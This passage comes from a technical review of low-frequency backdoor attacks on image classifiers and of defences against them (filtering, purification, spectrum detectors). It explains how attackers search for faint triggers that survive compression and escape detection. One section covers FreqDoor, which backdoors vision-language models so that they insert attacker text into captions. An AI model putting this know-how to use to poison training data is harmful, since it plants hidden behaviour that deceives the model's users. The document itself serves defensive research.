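The lack of weights, which Liu and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that add everything into one score, is less of an advantage than it sounds because the preferred values partly serve the same purpose. The printed algorithm measures the distance to these values without putting the scores on a common scale. For example, two triggers might have the same loss. One has a size of 0.3 and a position score of 9, which is about 1.0 away from the preferred values. The other has a size of 1.0 and a position score of 8, which is only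 0.6 away. The algorithm would prefer the second trigger, although it is more than three times as large, because position scores are bigger numbers and so affect the distance more.

#### What the search costs

The search tests 210 candidates, ten starting triggers and ten more in each of 20 generations. Liu and colleagues ran it on a workstation with one RTX 4090 graphics card. For CIFAR-10, they report a time of 421 seconds in the published paper and about 370 seconds elsewhere in the longer version. That is about two seconds per candidate, so the subset of training data must be small. The slowest of their five datasets, a collection of celebrity faces called CelebA, took 2,080 seconds. Changing the surrogate on CIFAR-10 from ResNet18 to GoogLeNet, which is slower to train, raised the time to 1,197 seconds. An attacker with one good gaming computer could run any of these searches.

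### Results without any defence

Qiao et al. and Liu et al. used the same victim architectures on four datasets, with a poison rate of 5%. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of everyday objects, and the CelebA task combines three features, such as smiling, into eight classes. Each pair of figures gives clean accuracy and then attack success rate (ASR).

| Dataset | Clean accuracy without poisoning | LFBA | LADDER |
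| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Road signs | 98.55% | 98.42%, 99.97% | 98.37%, 99.93% |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.14% | 92.91%, 99.88% | 92.82%, 99.99% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.60% | 53.64%, 99.90% | 54.20%, 99.54% |
| CelebA | 79.20% | 78.79%, 99.91% | 79.57%, 99.90% |

LFBA and LADDER both work almost every time and reduce the victim model's accuracy by less than one percentage point. LADDER's poisoned CelebA model was slightly more accurate than the unpoisoned one, most likely by chance, which gives some idea of how much these figures vary from run to run. The differences between the two attacks are too small and inconsistent to favour either.

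Comparisons with older attacks need some care because an attack's reported results can differ between papers. On CIFAR-10, FIBA has an ASR of 68.83% in the earlier LFBA preprint but 97.60% in the LADDER paper, which has several of the same authors. FIBA's clean accuracy is 91.13% in both. LADDER does not explain the change in ASR.

The poison rate matters more. Qiao and colleagues tested LFBA at rates from 0.1% to 10%. On CIFAR-10, poisoning 0.5% of the training set, or 250 images, still gave an ASR above 86%, but poisoning 50 images gave only around 20%. On road signs, about 39 images were enough for an ASR of around 80%. The near-perfect results in the table therefore come from a fairly high poison rate.

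### Whether a trigger works on other architectures

An attacker who doesn't know the victim's architecture needs triggers that work on models unlike the surrogate. Liu and colleagues searched for a CIFAR-10 trigger on each of four architectures, then used each trigger to poison the training of all four. Three are convolutional networks (VGG16, ResNet18 and GoogLeNet), and the fourth is a vision transformer (ViT), which divides a picture into patches and learns how they relate to one another. The table gives the ASR after 50 passes through the data.

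| Surrogate | Victim: VGG16 | Victim: ResNet18 | Victim: GoogLeNet | Victim: ViT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG16 | 99.86% | 99.97% | 99.82% | 99.48% |
| ResNet18 | 99.07% | 99.42% | 99.62% | 99.93% |
| GoogLeNet | 99.51% | 99.58% | 99.17% | 99.61% |
| ViT | 99.52% | 99.88% | 99.40% | 99.66% |

The attack success rate never falls below 99.07%. It averages 99.53% when the surrogate and victim have the same architecture and 99.62% when they differ, so an attacker gains nothing by matching the victim's architecture and does not need to know what it is.

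The results in the table may be this even because the surrogate provides information that holds for every architecture, or because the task is so easy that the surrogate hardly matters. With 2,500 poisoned images, even the plain BadNets patch had an ASR of 98.24% on this dataset. Repeating the experiment with 50 or 100 poisoned images, where LFBA begins to fail, would show much more clearly whether the choice of surrogate matters.

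The experiment also varies only the architecture. Liu and colleagues point out that the surrogate and victim learn from the same dataset at the same poison rate, which they think partly explains the consistent results. A real victim might add other data, which would lower the poison rate, or alter the pictures during training. Mirroring, a common alteration, preserves the shape of a cosine wave but swaps its light and dark areas if its horizontal index is odd. A model trained on randomly mirrored pictures would then get two opposite versions of the same wave, both with the target label. It could learn both, but the attacker would do better to include mirroring when testing candidates on the surrogate.

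### What the search buys

On unprocessed CIFAR-10 images, attacks with hand-designed triggers achieve as high an ASR as those with searched triggers. SIG, which adds a fixed pattern of stripes, has an ASR of 99.98%, and WaNet, which slightly warps the image, reaches 99.94%. The benefit of searching must therefore be a fainter trigger that also sits at low frequencies and has a similar ASR.

The next table compares sizes on CIFAR-10. Qiao and colleagues do not report LFBA's size, but they give its peak signal-to-noise ratio as 44.31 decibels. For a colour picture with 3,072 values, this converts to a size of $\sqrt{3072}\times 10^{-44.31/20}$, or about 0.34.

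| Trigger | How the attacker chooses it | Size | ASR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BadNets | Fixed patch | 2.74 | 98.24% |
| FTrojan | Two waves picked by hand, at middle and high frequencies | 0.485 | 99.82% |
| Random low-frequency noise | No search | 0.25 | 86.1% |
| Random low-frequency noise | No search | 0.5 | 95.9% |
| Random low-frequency noise | No search | 1.0 | 99.0% |
| LFBA | Search with one score | 0.34 | 99.88% |
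| LADDER | Search with three scores | 0.318 | 99.95% |
| LADDER, effectiveness only | Search with one score | 2.94 | 99.88% |
| LADDER, size and position only | Search without a surrogate | 0.202 | 94.83% |

(Liu and colleagues give LADDER's ASR as 99.95% in one table and 99.99% in another, a difference of a few pictures in 10,000.)

LADDER's trigger is about a third smaller than FTrojan's, even though FTrojan uses frequencies that models learn more easily. It is only slightly smaller than LFBA's, so going from one score to three did little to make the trigger fainter on this dataset. On house numbers, WaNet's trigger was smaller than LADDER's (0.197 compared with 0.278) and still reached an ASR of 99.17%.

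Random noise is the most natural baseline for a search, and LADDER clearly beats it. Judging by the noise results, noise of LADDER's size would reach an ASR of roughly 90%, and noise three times as large still failed on about one picture in a hundred. But the two triggers differ in more than how they were found. The noise fills a block of nine neighbouring coefficients, whereas LADDER concentrates its changes on three in each channel. If Liu and colleagues had drawn 210 random patterns, tested each on a surrogate and kept the best, the comparison would show what crossover, mutation and sorting add. Without that test, some of the gap may come from LADDER having many attempts.

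For the last row of the table, Liu and colleagues left out the effectiveness score, so the search never trained a surrogate and took about ten seconds. The resulting trigger was smaller than LADDER's usual one and still had an ASR of 94.83%. A search for the smallest trigger should in principle end with no trigger, but presumably the preferred size of 0.4 and the small number of generations prevented that.

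Training on the surrogate accounts for nearly all of the search time and raises the ASR by about five percentage points. Part of that gain probably comes from the larger trigger, since the size also rises from 0.202 to 0.318. Liu and colleagues did not run the search without a surrogate at the larger size, which would have separated the two effects. Five points matter to an attacker who needs the trigger to work every time. But so small a gain suggests that usable low-frequency triggers are common when 5% of the data carries them, as does the success of a search that tests 210 candidates out of more than $10^{18}$ combinations.

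The size score has a much clearer effect. When the search optimized only effectiveness, the trigger grew to 2.94, more than nine times its usual size, with no gain in ASR. When it optimized effectiveness and position, the size was 3.51. The other scores don't penalize large triggers, so the attacker needs the size score to keep the trigger small.

### A trigger from a formula

*Checkerboard* does not search for a trigger. Its attacker can design one without a surrogate model or any pictures, knowing only that the victim classifies natural images. Because the attack is clean-label, the attacker needs access only to pictures of the target class to carry it out.

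The idea is to find the pattern that stands out most from the ordinary variation between pictures. A measure called the Fisher discriminant ratio puts a number on this. It takes the squared distance between the average clean picture and the average triggered picture, seen from the most revealing direction, and divides it by the variation within the two groups. For a pattern $g$ added at strength $\alpha$, the ratio is

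$$\frac{\alpha^2}{2}\; g^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} g ,$$

where the matrix $\Sigma$ describes how pixels vary together in natural images. The inverse $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives high marks to patterns that natural images rarely contain.

An attacker with no data can't estimate $\Sigma$. *Checkerboard* replaces its inverse with a simple assumption, that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness, and uses the same pattern in all three colour channels. The attacker then has to maximise

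$$\lambda\sum_i g_i^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\sim j} w_{ij}\,(g_i-g_j)^2 ,$$

where every $g_i$ lies between −1 and 1, the second sum runs over all pairs of adjacent pixels, and $\lambda$ and the $w_{ij}$ are positive constants. Each term in the first sum is largest when $g_i$ is 1 or −1. Each term in the second is largest when two neighbours have opposite extreme values. A checkerboard meets all of these conditions at once, so it is the best pattern whatever the constants are.

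The proof covers only this measure of how much a pattern stands out. *Checkerboard* tests by experiment whether a model will learn the pattern. On CIFAR-10, adding the pattern to 20 training pictures (0.04% of the training set) at a strength of ten grey levels gave an ASR of 95.72%. LFBA had an ASR of only around 20% with 50 pictures, even though its attacker was free to use false labels, which normally makes the task easier. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, 520 poisoned pictures and a strength of 16 grey levels gave an ASR above 83%.

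*Checkerboard* achieves this with a more visible trigger. Changing every pixel by ten grey levels gives the trigger a size of about 2.17, nearly seven times that of LADDER's, so the two results do not show which attack is more efficient at equal strength. The pattern also alternates from one pixel to the next, which is the worst choice for surviving compression, as the JPEG tests of this trigger showed.

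The formula helps to explain why a low-frequency attacker has to search. Natural variation generally shrinks as frequency rises, so the same criterion, applied within LFBA's low-frequency region, would tend to favour the corner with the highest permitted frequencies. LADDER's position score pulls the trigger towards the opposite corner, where waves survive better but are harder for a model to pick out. *Checkerboard* has a formula because it optimises only how easily a model can pick out the trigger. An attacker who also wants the trigger to survive has to find a compromise by trial.

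## Whether blurring, denoising and compression remove the trigger

Qiao and colleagues tested whether the LFBA trigger survives filtering, and Liu and colleagues did the same for LADDER. Both teams trained classifiers on poisoned CIFAR-10 images and filtered the triggered test images just before classification. Blurring and denoising hardly affected either trigger. JPEG compression weakened both triggers more, but the classifiers still gave at least three quarters of the triggered images the target label.

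### What each filter does

A Gaussian filter blurs like a mean filter but gives the most weight to the centre pixel. With weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in each direction, it leaves 96% of the slow (3,3) wave in a 32 by 32 picture and about 0.1% of the fast (28,28) wave. This Gaussian filter removes fine detail more thoroughly than the 3 by 3 mean filter, which leaves 8% of the fast wave.

A Wiener filter also averages, but does so less where the picture is busy. In its common form, the new value of a pixel $x$ is

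$$\hat{x} \;=\; m + \frac{\max(s^2-n^2,\,0)}{s^2}\,(x-m),$$

where $m$ and $s^2$ are the mean and variance of the pixels in a small window, and $n^2$ is an estimate of the noise variance. In a patch of plain sky, $s^2$ is close to $n^2$, so the pixel moves almost all the way to the local average. At a sharp edge, $s^2$ is much larger and the pixel stays nearly as it was.

BM3D, a more elaborate denoiser, finds small patches that look alike, stacks them and applies a frequency transform to the whole stack. Real structure repeats from patch to patch and produces a few large coefficients, while noise produces many small ones. BM3D sets the small coefficients to zero, reverses the transform and averages the cleaned patches back into the picture. A slow wave mostly adds to the lowest-frequency coefficients, which are already large in most natural patches, so zeroing the small ones rarely removes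 it.

JPEG rounds the DCT coefficients of each 8 by 8 block to multiples of a step size, which is larger at lower quality settings. Most JPEG software also separates brightness from colour and stores the colour at half the resolution.

### Why JPEG should be harder on faint triggers

Blurring multiplies a sine wave by a constant, so faint and strong triggers of the same frequency lose the same share of their strength. But JPEG's rounding error can be as large as half a quantization step, however faint the trigger is.

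LADDER's trigger changes CIFAR-10 pixels by about 1.5 grey levels on average. If it brightened an 8 by 8 block evenly by that amount, the block's lowest-frequency coefficient, which is eight times its average brightness, would rise by 12. With the standard table for quality 50, JPEG rounds this coefficient to a multiple of 16. The rounded value would therefore either rise by 16, brightening the block by 2 grey levels, or stay the same.

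The outcome depends on where the original value lay between two steps. If every position is equally likely, the coefficient moves in 12 cases out of 16. The average change is still 12, so rounding does not weaken the slow trigger overall, but it makes the trigger uneven, a little too strong in three blocks out of four and missing from the fourth. A trigger a quarter as strong would be missing from 13 blocks out of 16. Because a CIFAR-10 picture has only 16 blocks, these errors do not average out completely.

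At quality 90, common JPEG software reduces the step for the lowest coefficient from 16 to 3. A change of 12 is then four steps, so it survives intact. On this reasoning, compression at quality 50 should harm LFBA and LADDER more than a blur does, and compression at quality 90 should hardly affect them. Blurring should damage a small, high-contrast patch more than JPEG does.

### Results on CIFAR-10

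The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) after each filter, with the clean accuracy of the LFBA model in the second column. The LADDER figures come from Liu and colleagues and the rest from Qiao and colleagues. LFBA-Full uses the same search as LFBA but covers coefficients from the whole spectrum.

| Filter | Clean accuracy (LFBA) | BadNets | FTrojan | LFBA-Full | LFBA | LADDER |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
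| None | 92.91% | 98.78% | 99.82% | 99.73% | 99.88% | 99.95% |
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 | 72.23% | 15.11% | 6.47% | 7.81% | 98.52% | 95.17% |
| Gaussian, 5 by 5 | 53.54% | 6.88% | 3.25% | 3.59% | 97.27% | 94.33% |
| Wiener, 3 by 3 | 71.92% | 96.02% | 10.54% | 6.93% | 98.22% | 94.83% |
| Wiener, 5 by 5 | 52.03% | 90.81% | 5.28% | 3.66% | 95.65% | 92.65% |
| BM3D, weaker | 88.31% | 98.44% | 15.84% | 13.58% | 99.09% | not tested |
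| BM3D, stronger | 86.70% | 94.07% | 19.33% | 18.69% | 98.04% | not tested |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 82.72% | 97.85% | 9.36% | 9.54% | 89.75% | 89.86% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 76.19% | 92.59% | 8.58% | 8.54% | 75.93% | 79.79% |
| Average after filtering | | 73.97% | 9.83% | 9.04% | 94.06% | 90.23% |

The choice of frequencies matters a great deal, since LFBA averaged 94.06% and the full-spectrum version 9.04%, although both triggers come from the same search and work almost perfectly on unfiltered pictures. The full-spectrum results also serve as a control for the possibility that a damaged picture receives the target label merely because the model can no longer recognise it. After the 5 by 5 Gaussian filter, only 3.59% of the pictures with the full-spectrum trigger received that label, so the filter alone does not push pictures into the target class.

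LADDER's average includes two brightness changes (91.94% and 83.32%) but not BM3D, so it is not directly comparable with LFBA's. On the six filters both teams used, LFBA averages 92.6% and LADDER 91.1%. These results show no benefit from LADDER's position score.

The JPEG prediction is well supported at quality 50, where both low-frequency triggers have their worst results. BadNets has an ASR of 92.59% at this quality, whereas a 3 by 3 Gaussian filter cuts it to 15.11%. Its trigger is about eight times the size of LFBA's, so JPEG's rounding leaves enough of the patch for the model to recognise. The patch also survives the Wiener filter, which preserves high contrast.

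A large trigger can still disappear under compression if it depends on coefficients with large quantization steps. Liu and colleagues also tested DUBA, which works on both pixels and frequencies and has a trigger about six times the size of LADDER's. DUBA's ASR was 8.80% after compression at quality 50.

The prediction fails at quality 90, where rounding should barely affect a slow change in brightness, yet both triggers lost about ten percentage points. The way JPEG stores colour may explain this. LADDER chooses coefficients separately for red, green and blue, so part of its trigger is a change in colour. If the software halves the colour resolution, each colour block covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original. A slow wave then completes twice as much of its cycle within a block and falls among coefficients with larger rounding steps. Repeating the test at full colour resolution would show whether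 this is the cause.

### Errors in the LADDER comparison

Liu and colleagues report that LADDER's average after processing is 50.09 percentage points higher than the average of eight alternatives. In the final conference version, four of the alternatives' averages are too high because they include the result on unprocessed pictures. Leaving that result out lowers FTrojan's average from 32.63% to about 24%. The averages for the LADDER variants that search the middle, high and full frequency ranges drop from 17–18.5% to about 8%, 7% and 7%. These corrections widen LADDER's lead to about 55 points.

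A second error is harder to correct. FIBA has the same clean accuracy (70.43%) and ASR (38.67%) under JPEG at quality 50 as under the stronger brightness change. One row is almost certainly a copy of the other, and readers can't tell which is genuine. FIBA would have been a useful test of the JPEG reasoning, since its trigger is low-frequency but much larger than LADDER's. It survived both Gaussian filters, with an ASR above 93%.

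The brightness results are odd for other triggers too. If the setting of 1.1 means a 10% increase, it should strengthen a fine pattern very slightly. Yet the ASR of the middle-frequency variant fell from 99.49% to 9.08%, and the same model's clean accuracy fell from 91.51% to 71.64%. The adjustment probably did more than multiply the pixel values by 1.1, so the blur and compression results are a safer basis for judging these triggers.

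### How much the search adds

Liu and colleagues repeated the LADDER search with some of its three scores switched off. The table gives the average ASR after processing.

| Scores used in the search | Size of trigger | ASR after processing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Effectiveness, size and position | 0.318 | 82.52% |
| Effectiveness and size | 0.401 | 24.94% |
| Effectiveness and position | 3.510 | 93.84% |
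| Size and position | 0.202 | 64.62% |
| Effectiveness only | 2.944 | 11.42% |

Without the position score, the triggers mostly failed after processing. Making the trigger larger did not compensate, since the large trigger found by searching for effectiveness alone had the lowest attack success rate. The position score therefore matters when the search can use the whole spectrum.

The complete version of LADDER averages 82.52% in this comparison and 90.23% in the main one. Since results for the same attack on the same dataset differ by nearly eight points, small gaps elsewhere may not mean much.

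It also makes it hard to tell how much the search helps. Judging by the noise experiment, random low-frequency noise of the same size as LADDER's trigger would have an ASR of about 84% after processing. The search either gained about six points over this unoptimised noise or gained nothing, depending on which of the two LADDER figures is more representative. An attacker who mainly wants the trigger to survive filtering gets most of the benefit just by using low frequencies.

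### What filtering costs the user

A defender has to filter every picture, and nearly all of them will be clean. The 5 by 5 Gaussian filter cut clean accuracy from about 92% to between 40% and 61%, depending on the model. With this filter, the LFBA model misclassified about 465 of every 1,000 clean pictures, up from 71, and still gave 97% of the triggered pictures the attacker's label. BM3D lowered clean accuracy by only roughly five or six points and suppressed FTrojan almost as well as the stronger blurs, but it had almost no effect on LFBA.

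These losses are so large partly because the models were trained on sharp pictures but tested on blurred ones. In *Checkerboard*, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was still 88.4% with a 5 by 5 mean filter and 89.7% with JPEG at quality 50, but those models had probably been trained on filtered pictures as well. That would also explain why one version of the trigger worked better under a stronger Gaussian blur (70.8%) than under a weaker one (43.5%), which would be strange if both tests used the same model.

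A developer who also filters the training pictures may therefore lose much less accuracy, but the model may then learn the trigger in its filtered form. Filtering the training pictures should help against triggers that the filter erases and do little against those it leaves almost unchanged.

Pictures are also compressed before training for reasons other than defence, because people usually store and share them in compressed formats. *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* points out that this undermines attacks that use compression artefacts as the trigger. Those attacks rely on the clean pictures being uncompressed, so the trigger no longer distinguishes the poisoned pictures when all pictures are compressed in the same way.

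### A coarser checkerboard

To resist filtering, an attacker using the *Checkerboard* trigger can build the pattern from squares of 2 by 2 pixels instead of single pixels. Models learn this coarser pattern less easily. With 20 poisoned pictures and no filter, its ASR was only 33.93%, compared with 95.72% for the fine pattern. The attacker therefore used 100 poisoned pictures in the filtering tests, five times as many as for the fine pattern, and in some tests also doubled the strength of the trigger after training.

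| Filter on CIFAR-10 | Fine pattern | Fine, doubled | Coarse pattern | Coarse, doubled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean, 3 by 3 | 65.07% | 88.57% | 23.92% | 81.17% |
| Mean, 5 by 5 | 1.18% | 1.36% | 15.30% | 72.64% |
| Gaussian, 3 by 3 (medium) | 0.67% | 0.67% | 70.84% | 99.84% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 0.80% | 0.78% | 23.87% | 94.64% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0.85% | 0.95% | 3.10% | 52.67% |
| Highest quarter of DCT grid removed | 0.69% | 0.70% | 25.31% | 88.43% |

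A mean filter weakens the fine and coarse patterns equally, so the arithmetic does not support reading the mean-filter results as evidence that lower frequencies survive better. In the fine pattern, values alternate +1, −1, +1 along a line, and averaging three neighbouring values leaves a third of the original height, with the sign reversed. In the coarse pattern, every pixel has one equal and one opposite neighbour, which cancel, so a third remains there too. Over both directions, a 3 by 3 mean filter leaves one ninth of either pattern, and a 5 by 5 filter leaves one twenty-fifth.

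The coarse pattern's advantage under the 5 by 5 filter must therefore have another cause. On CIFAR-10, the extra poisoned pictures are an obvious candidate. But on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the attacker used only 25% more poisoned pictures, and the ASR under the same filter still rose from 10.53% to 43.64%, which the calculation does not explain.

The Gaussian result is better evidence. At the medium setting, the filter leaves about 20% of the coarse pattern but only 0.9% of the fine one. The JPEG results also fit the earlier reasoning about strength. Doubling the coarse trigger's strength raised its ASR from 3% to 53% at quality 50, but doubling the fine trigger's strength made no difference because rounding had erased it. An attacker with a faint low-frequency trigger could also try strengthening it, at the risk of making it visible.

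*Checkerboard* also considers an adaptive defender who knows the exact pattern, measures how much of the fine checkerboard each picture contains, and subtracts it. Clean accuracy stayed at 94.72%, far higher than with blurring, but the ASR was still 50.04% and rose to 89.19% when the attacker doubled the trigger.

This is surprising, because the subtraction should remove the trigger completely. If the trigger increases a picture's checkerboard component by 10 grey levels, subtracting the whole component should give the same result as subtracting it from the clean picture. Clipping could prevent this. A white pixel can't become brighter, so the trigger is incomplete there, and subtracting a complete checkerboard leaves a faint pattern behind. A stronger trigger would cause more clipping, which fits the higher ASR. If the defender knew the attacker's coefficients, similar subtraction might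 work better against LFBA or LADDER, whose triggers are fainter and would clip fewer pixels.

### Vision-language models

Filtering can affect the same kind of trigger very differently in different models. *FreqDoor* (Prodhan, Hasan and Bhuiyan, 2026) attacked three vision-language models, which respond in words to a picture and a text prompt. Like FIBA, it makes its trigger by blending some of another image's wave amplitudes into the picture. A successful attack inserts the attacker's text into an otherwise sensible caption or answer.

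When the three models captioned photographs from Flickr8k, the ASR without filtering was at least 98.4% for each. JPEG compression reduced it to 64.0% for BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP and to 53.2% for LLaVA. The effect of Gaussian blur varied much more between models, reducing the ASR to 75.9% for InstructBLIP, 61.5% for BLIP-2 and 8.5% for LLaVA. The pattern was similar on COCO, a larger and more varied collection, where the ASR after blurring was 75.4% for InstructBLIP and 9.8% for LLaVA.

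The results show that whether a trigger survives a blur depends on the model as well as the trigger. They are weaker evidence about low frequencies, since FreqDoor's method can blend any chosen band. FreqDoor's attacker also has much more power than a black-box poisoner, with full access to the model and control of its training, and Prodhan and colleagues put the trigger in 40% of their training examples. Even with these advantages, JPEG compression stopped a third or more of the attacks that had succeeded on Flickr8k.

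### Stronger filters

Defenders have more powerful options than a fixed blur, such as a diffusion model, which is a generative model that learns to turn noisy pictures into realistic ones. They damage the picture to try to destroy any trigger, then use the diffusion model to restore the lost detail. ZIP (zero-shot image purification) damages the picture with a simple operation such as blurring, while SampDetox adds random noise.

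Miah and Bi (2026), in *Lite-BD*, compared these two with a lighter method of their own. All three need only a model's answers, so a customer who pays to query someone else's model could use them. Lite-BD works in two stages:

1. The defender shrinks the picture by a random factor and enlarges it again with a super-resolution network, which fills in plausible detail. If the model's label changes, the defender assumes that the original picture carried a trigger and uses the rebuilt version.
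2. If the label stays the same, the defender takes the Fourier transform and divides the frequencies into rings around the lowest one. The defender removes one ring at a time and checks the label after each removal. If removing a ring changes the label, the defender keeps that version and sharpens it. If several rings do so, the defender chooses the one with the highest frequency, which usually does the least harm to the picture.

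If neither stage changes the label, the defender treats the picture as clean and returns it untouched.

One of the ten attacks compared used the smooth, low-frequency trigger from *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*. The table gives the ASR for that trigger and the clean accuracy under each defence. ShrinkPad is an older method that shrinks the picture and pads the edges. The Lite-BD figures are for the version that uses the Real-ESRGAN network.

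| Defence | CIFAR-10 ASR | CIFAR-10 clean accuracy | Road signs ASR | Road signs clean accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.7% | 94.4% | 99.4% | 92.7% |
| ShrinkPad | 96.8% | 67.5% | 6.6% | 6.9% |
| ZIP | 74.8% | 88.0% | 87.6% | 92.9% |
| SampDetox | 40.0% | 78.1% | 51.0% | 87.8% |
| Lite-BD | 1.6% | 88.4% | 0.0% | 85.0% |

ZIP's poor result is expected, because its diffusion model works from a blurred image that still contains the smooth trigger. Shrinking and enlarging the image fails for the same reason. On CIFAR-10, the ASR was 94.4% with only the first stage of Lite-BD and 21.1% with only the second.

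Lite-BD's 1.6% may be optimistic. In the experiment that separated the two stages, which used 1,000 random pictures, the complete method left an ASR of 11.1%. On two other architectures, DenseNet-121 and MobileNetV1, it left 7.8% and 12.8%. These are still large reductions, and Lite-BD reduces accuracy far less than a 5 by 5 Gaussian filter does. It is also faster than ZIP and SampDetox, taking 0.12 seconds for each CIFAR-10 picture with the smooth trigger, compared with 0.99 and 4.91.

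None of the stronger filters removes the trigger in every case. On CIFAR-10, ZIP and SampDetox left the ASR of a 6 by 6 pixel BadNets patch at 100% and 98.8%, respectively, possibly because the diffusion model rebuilt the patch as part of the picture. Lite-BD reduced the ASR to 2.4% on CIFAR-10 but only to 54.4% on road signs.

Miah and Bi did not test LFBA or LADDER, which would probably be harder for Lite-BD. A LADDER trigger near coefficient (2,2) completes only one cycle across the picture in each direction, so its frequency is about 6% of the way from the lowest to the highest. If the defender used ten rings of equal width, most of the trigger would lie in the innermost one, along with the picture's overall brightness and broadest shapes. Removing that ring could change the label of a clean picture as easily as that of a triggered one. The attacker might also spread the trigger over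 several rings and train the model to respond to any part of it, so removing a single ring would not be enough.

Adding noise may work better against these faint triggers, because noise also affects low frequencies. The DCT preserves distances, so independent pixel noise adds equally to every coefficient, whatever its frequency. LADDER's trigger has a size of 0.318, or about 0.11 per coefficient when spread evenly over nine. Pixel noise with a standard deviation of 0.11, or 27 grey levels, would be as large as the trigger in every coefficient it uses. The model could still recognise the trigger by combining all nine, so the defender might need more noise, and the diffusion model would then have to generate more of the picture. SampDetox left a lower ASR than ZIP for the smooth trigger on both CIFAR-10 and road signs, although ZIP was slightly better on Fashion-MNIST (31.8% compared with 35.8%).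 Running SampDetox on LFBA and LADDER at several noise levels would show whether a defender can remove such a trigger before the picture becomes unrecognisable.

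## Detecting images that carry a trigger

Unlike a filter, a detector leaves clean images unaltered and rejects those that seem to carry a trigger, so its main drawback is false alarms. A defender who has never seen the trigger must assume how triggered images differ from clean ones. Some detectors assume that a trigger leaves unusual traces in the image's frequencies. Others assume that the model responds unusually to a triggered image, for instance by predicting the same class however much the image is changed. Low-frequency triggers put both assumptions in doubt, although much of the published evidence consists of graphs compared by eye.

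### Looking for high-frequency traces

A sticker used as a trigger adds high frequencies to a picture because its edges are sharp. A faint second picture blended into the first also adds them because it makes neighbouring pixels less alike. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* describes a detector based on these high frequencies that requires neither the victim's model nor an example of the attacker's trigger.

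The defender starts with clean images and makes an altered copy of each by adding a white block, a coloured block, random noise, a shadow or a faint second image. The defender then computes the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of all the images and trains a classifier to tell the clean ones from the altered ones. On CIFAR-10, this detector caught between 90.5% and 100% of the images carrying each of seven triggers, all absent from its training data. Its average detection rate across three datasets was 98.5%. A detector trained on the pixels caught only 1.4% of the CIFAR-10 images with a BadNets patch.

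The paper's overall accuracy figures, from test sets that were half clean, imply false positive rates of about 2% on CIFAR-10 and 12% on road signs. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and used on road signs wrongly flagged about 63% of clean pictures. Further training on 100 clean road-sign pictures and their altered copies cut this to 17%, but detection of the Blend trigger, a faintly blended cartoon cat, fell from 96% to 46%. The defender therefore needs many clean pictures from the same source as the images being checked.

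### Spectra compared by eye

To test whether LFBA leaves such traces, Qiao and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 pictures with and without the trigger and plotted the results as heatmaps. The FTrojan heatmap had two bright spots and the FIBA heatmap a visible change of colour, while the LFBA heatmap looked like the clean one. They conclude that frequency inspection is ineffective against LFBA. Liu and colleagues made the same comparison for LADDER and got the same result, though they give the number of pictures averaged as 1,000 in the text and 5,000 in the caption. Neither team reports a detection rate.

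Comparing heatmaps by eye is a weak test for a trigger, because two heatmaps can look identical even when their underlying values differ measurably. LADDER's trigger changes nine coefficients by about 0.11 each, if the change is spread evenly. Suppose one of these coefficients naturally varies between pictures with a standard deviation of 1. A change of 0.11 would hardly show on a colour scale wide enough for the whole spectrum. But the average over 10,000 pictures has a standard error of only 0.01, so a defender who compared the signed averages numerically would find a difference of 11 standard errors. The defender would need thousands of triggered pictures and a clean set from the same source, which would be hard to get.

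The victim's model gives another reason for doubt, because it assigns more than 99% of LADDER's triggered pictures to the target class and still classifies most clean pictures correctly. A single picture evidently contains enough information to reveal the trigger. But the model learned from 2,500 labelled examples, which the defender doesn't have.

### Training the detector on smooth triggers

A defender can try training a detector on triggered images they make themselves. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* first retrained its detector on images carrying a single low-pass-filtered pattern. The detector recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on other filtered patterns.

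Retraining the detector on the paper's own optimised smooth trigger worked better. It reached 82.49% accuracy on that trigger and caught an average of 89.37% of pictures with filtered triggers it had not seen. According to the paper, this is because the optimised trigger lies closest to clean pictures in the detector's internal representation, so a boundary that excludes it also excludes cruder triggers.

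Screening with this detector cut the smooth trigger's attack success rate (ASR) from 97.25% to 19.72%, which implies it caught about 80% of the triggered pictures. If the test set was again half clean, the detector's accuracy of 82.49% would mean it also flagged about 15% of clean pictures. A service that receives few triggered pictures might find that many false alarms hard to accept. LFBA and LADDER would be harder to detect if their triggered pictures are even closer to clean ones.

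### Measured detection rates for a faint frequency trigger

In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) report measured rates for this kind of detector against a trigger designed to be hard to find in the pixels, the spectrum and the model's attention. Their attacker poisons data without access to the victim's model, as in LFBA and LADDER.

The attacker trains a preliminary model and chooses a picture from the target class. Grad-CAM then uses the model's gradients to map which regions of the picture contributed most to the prediction. The attacker multiplies the picture by this map, which darkens the other regions, and compares the discrete cosine transform (DCT) of the result with that of the original. The attacker assumes that the coefficients that barely change belong to the features the model relies on, and uses them as the trigger. To poison another picture, the attacker moves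 the same coefficients part of the way towards the trigger's values and limits how far any pixel can change.

The table shows the share of pictures the spectrum detector flagged. Animal-10 is a set of larger photographs of animals. The first row is correct only if the figures Yin and colleagues list for clean pictures are the shares the detector did not flag.

| Pictures | Flagged, road signs | Flagged, Animal-10 |
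| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 1.46% | 0% |
| BadNets | 100% | 99.08% |
| FIBA | 99.98% | 98.76% |
| WaNet | 6.11% | 4.36% |
| 3S-Attack | 1.46% | 0.98% |

On road signs, the detector flagged 3S-Attack's images exactly as often as clean ones. Yin and colleagues attribute this to the trigger being small and irregular, typically covering 1% to 5% of the spectrum. 3S-Attack does not restrict itself to low frequencies, so this result is evidence about faint, scattered changes more than about low-frequency ones. A detector that misses 3S-Attack could still easily miss LFBA, which changes road-sign images less. The root-mean-square change, converted from peak signal-to-noise ratios, is about 6 grey levels for 3S-Attack and less than 2 for LFBA.

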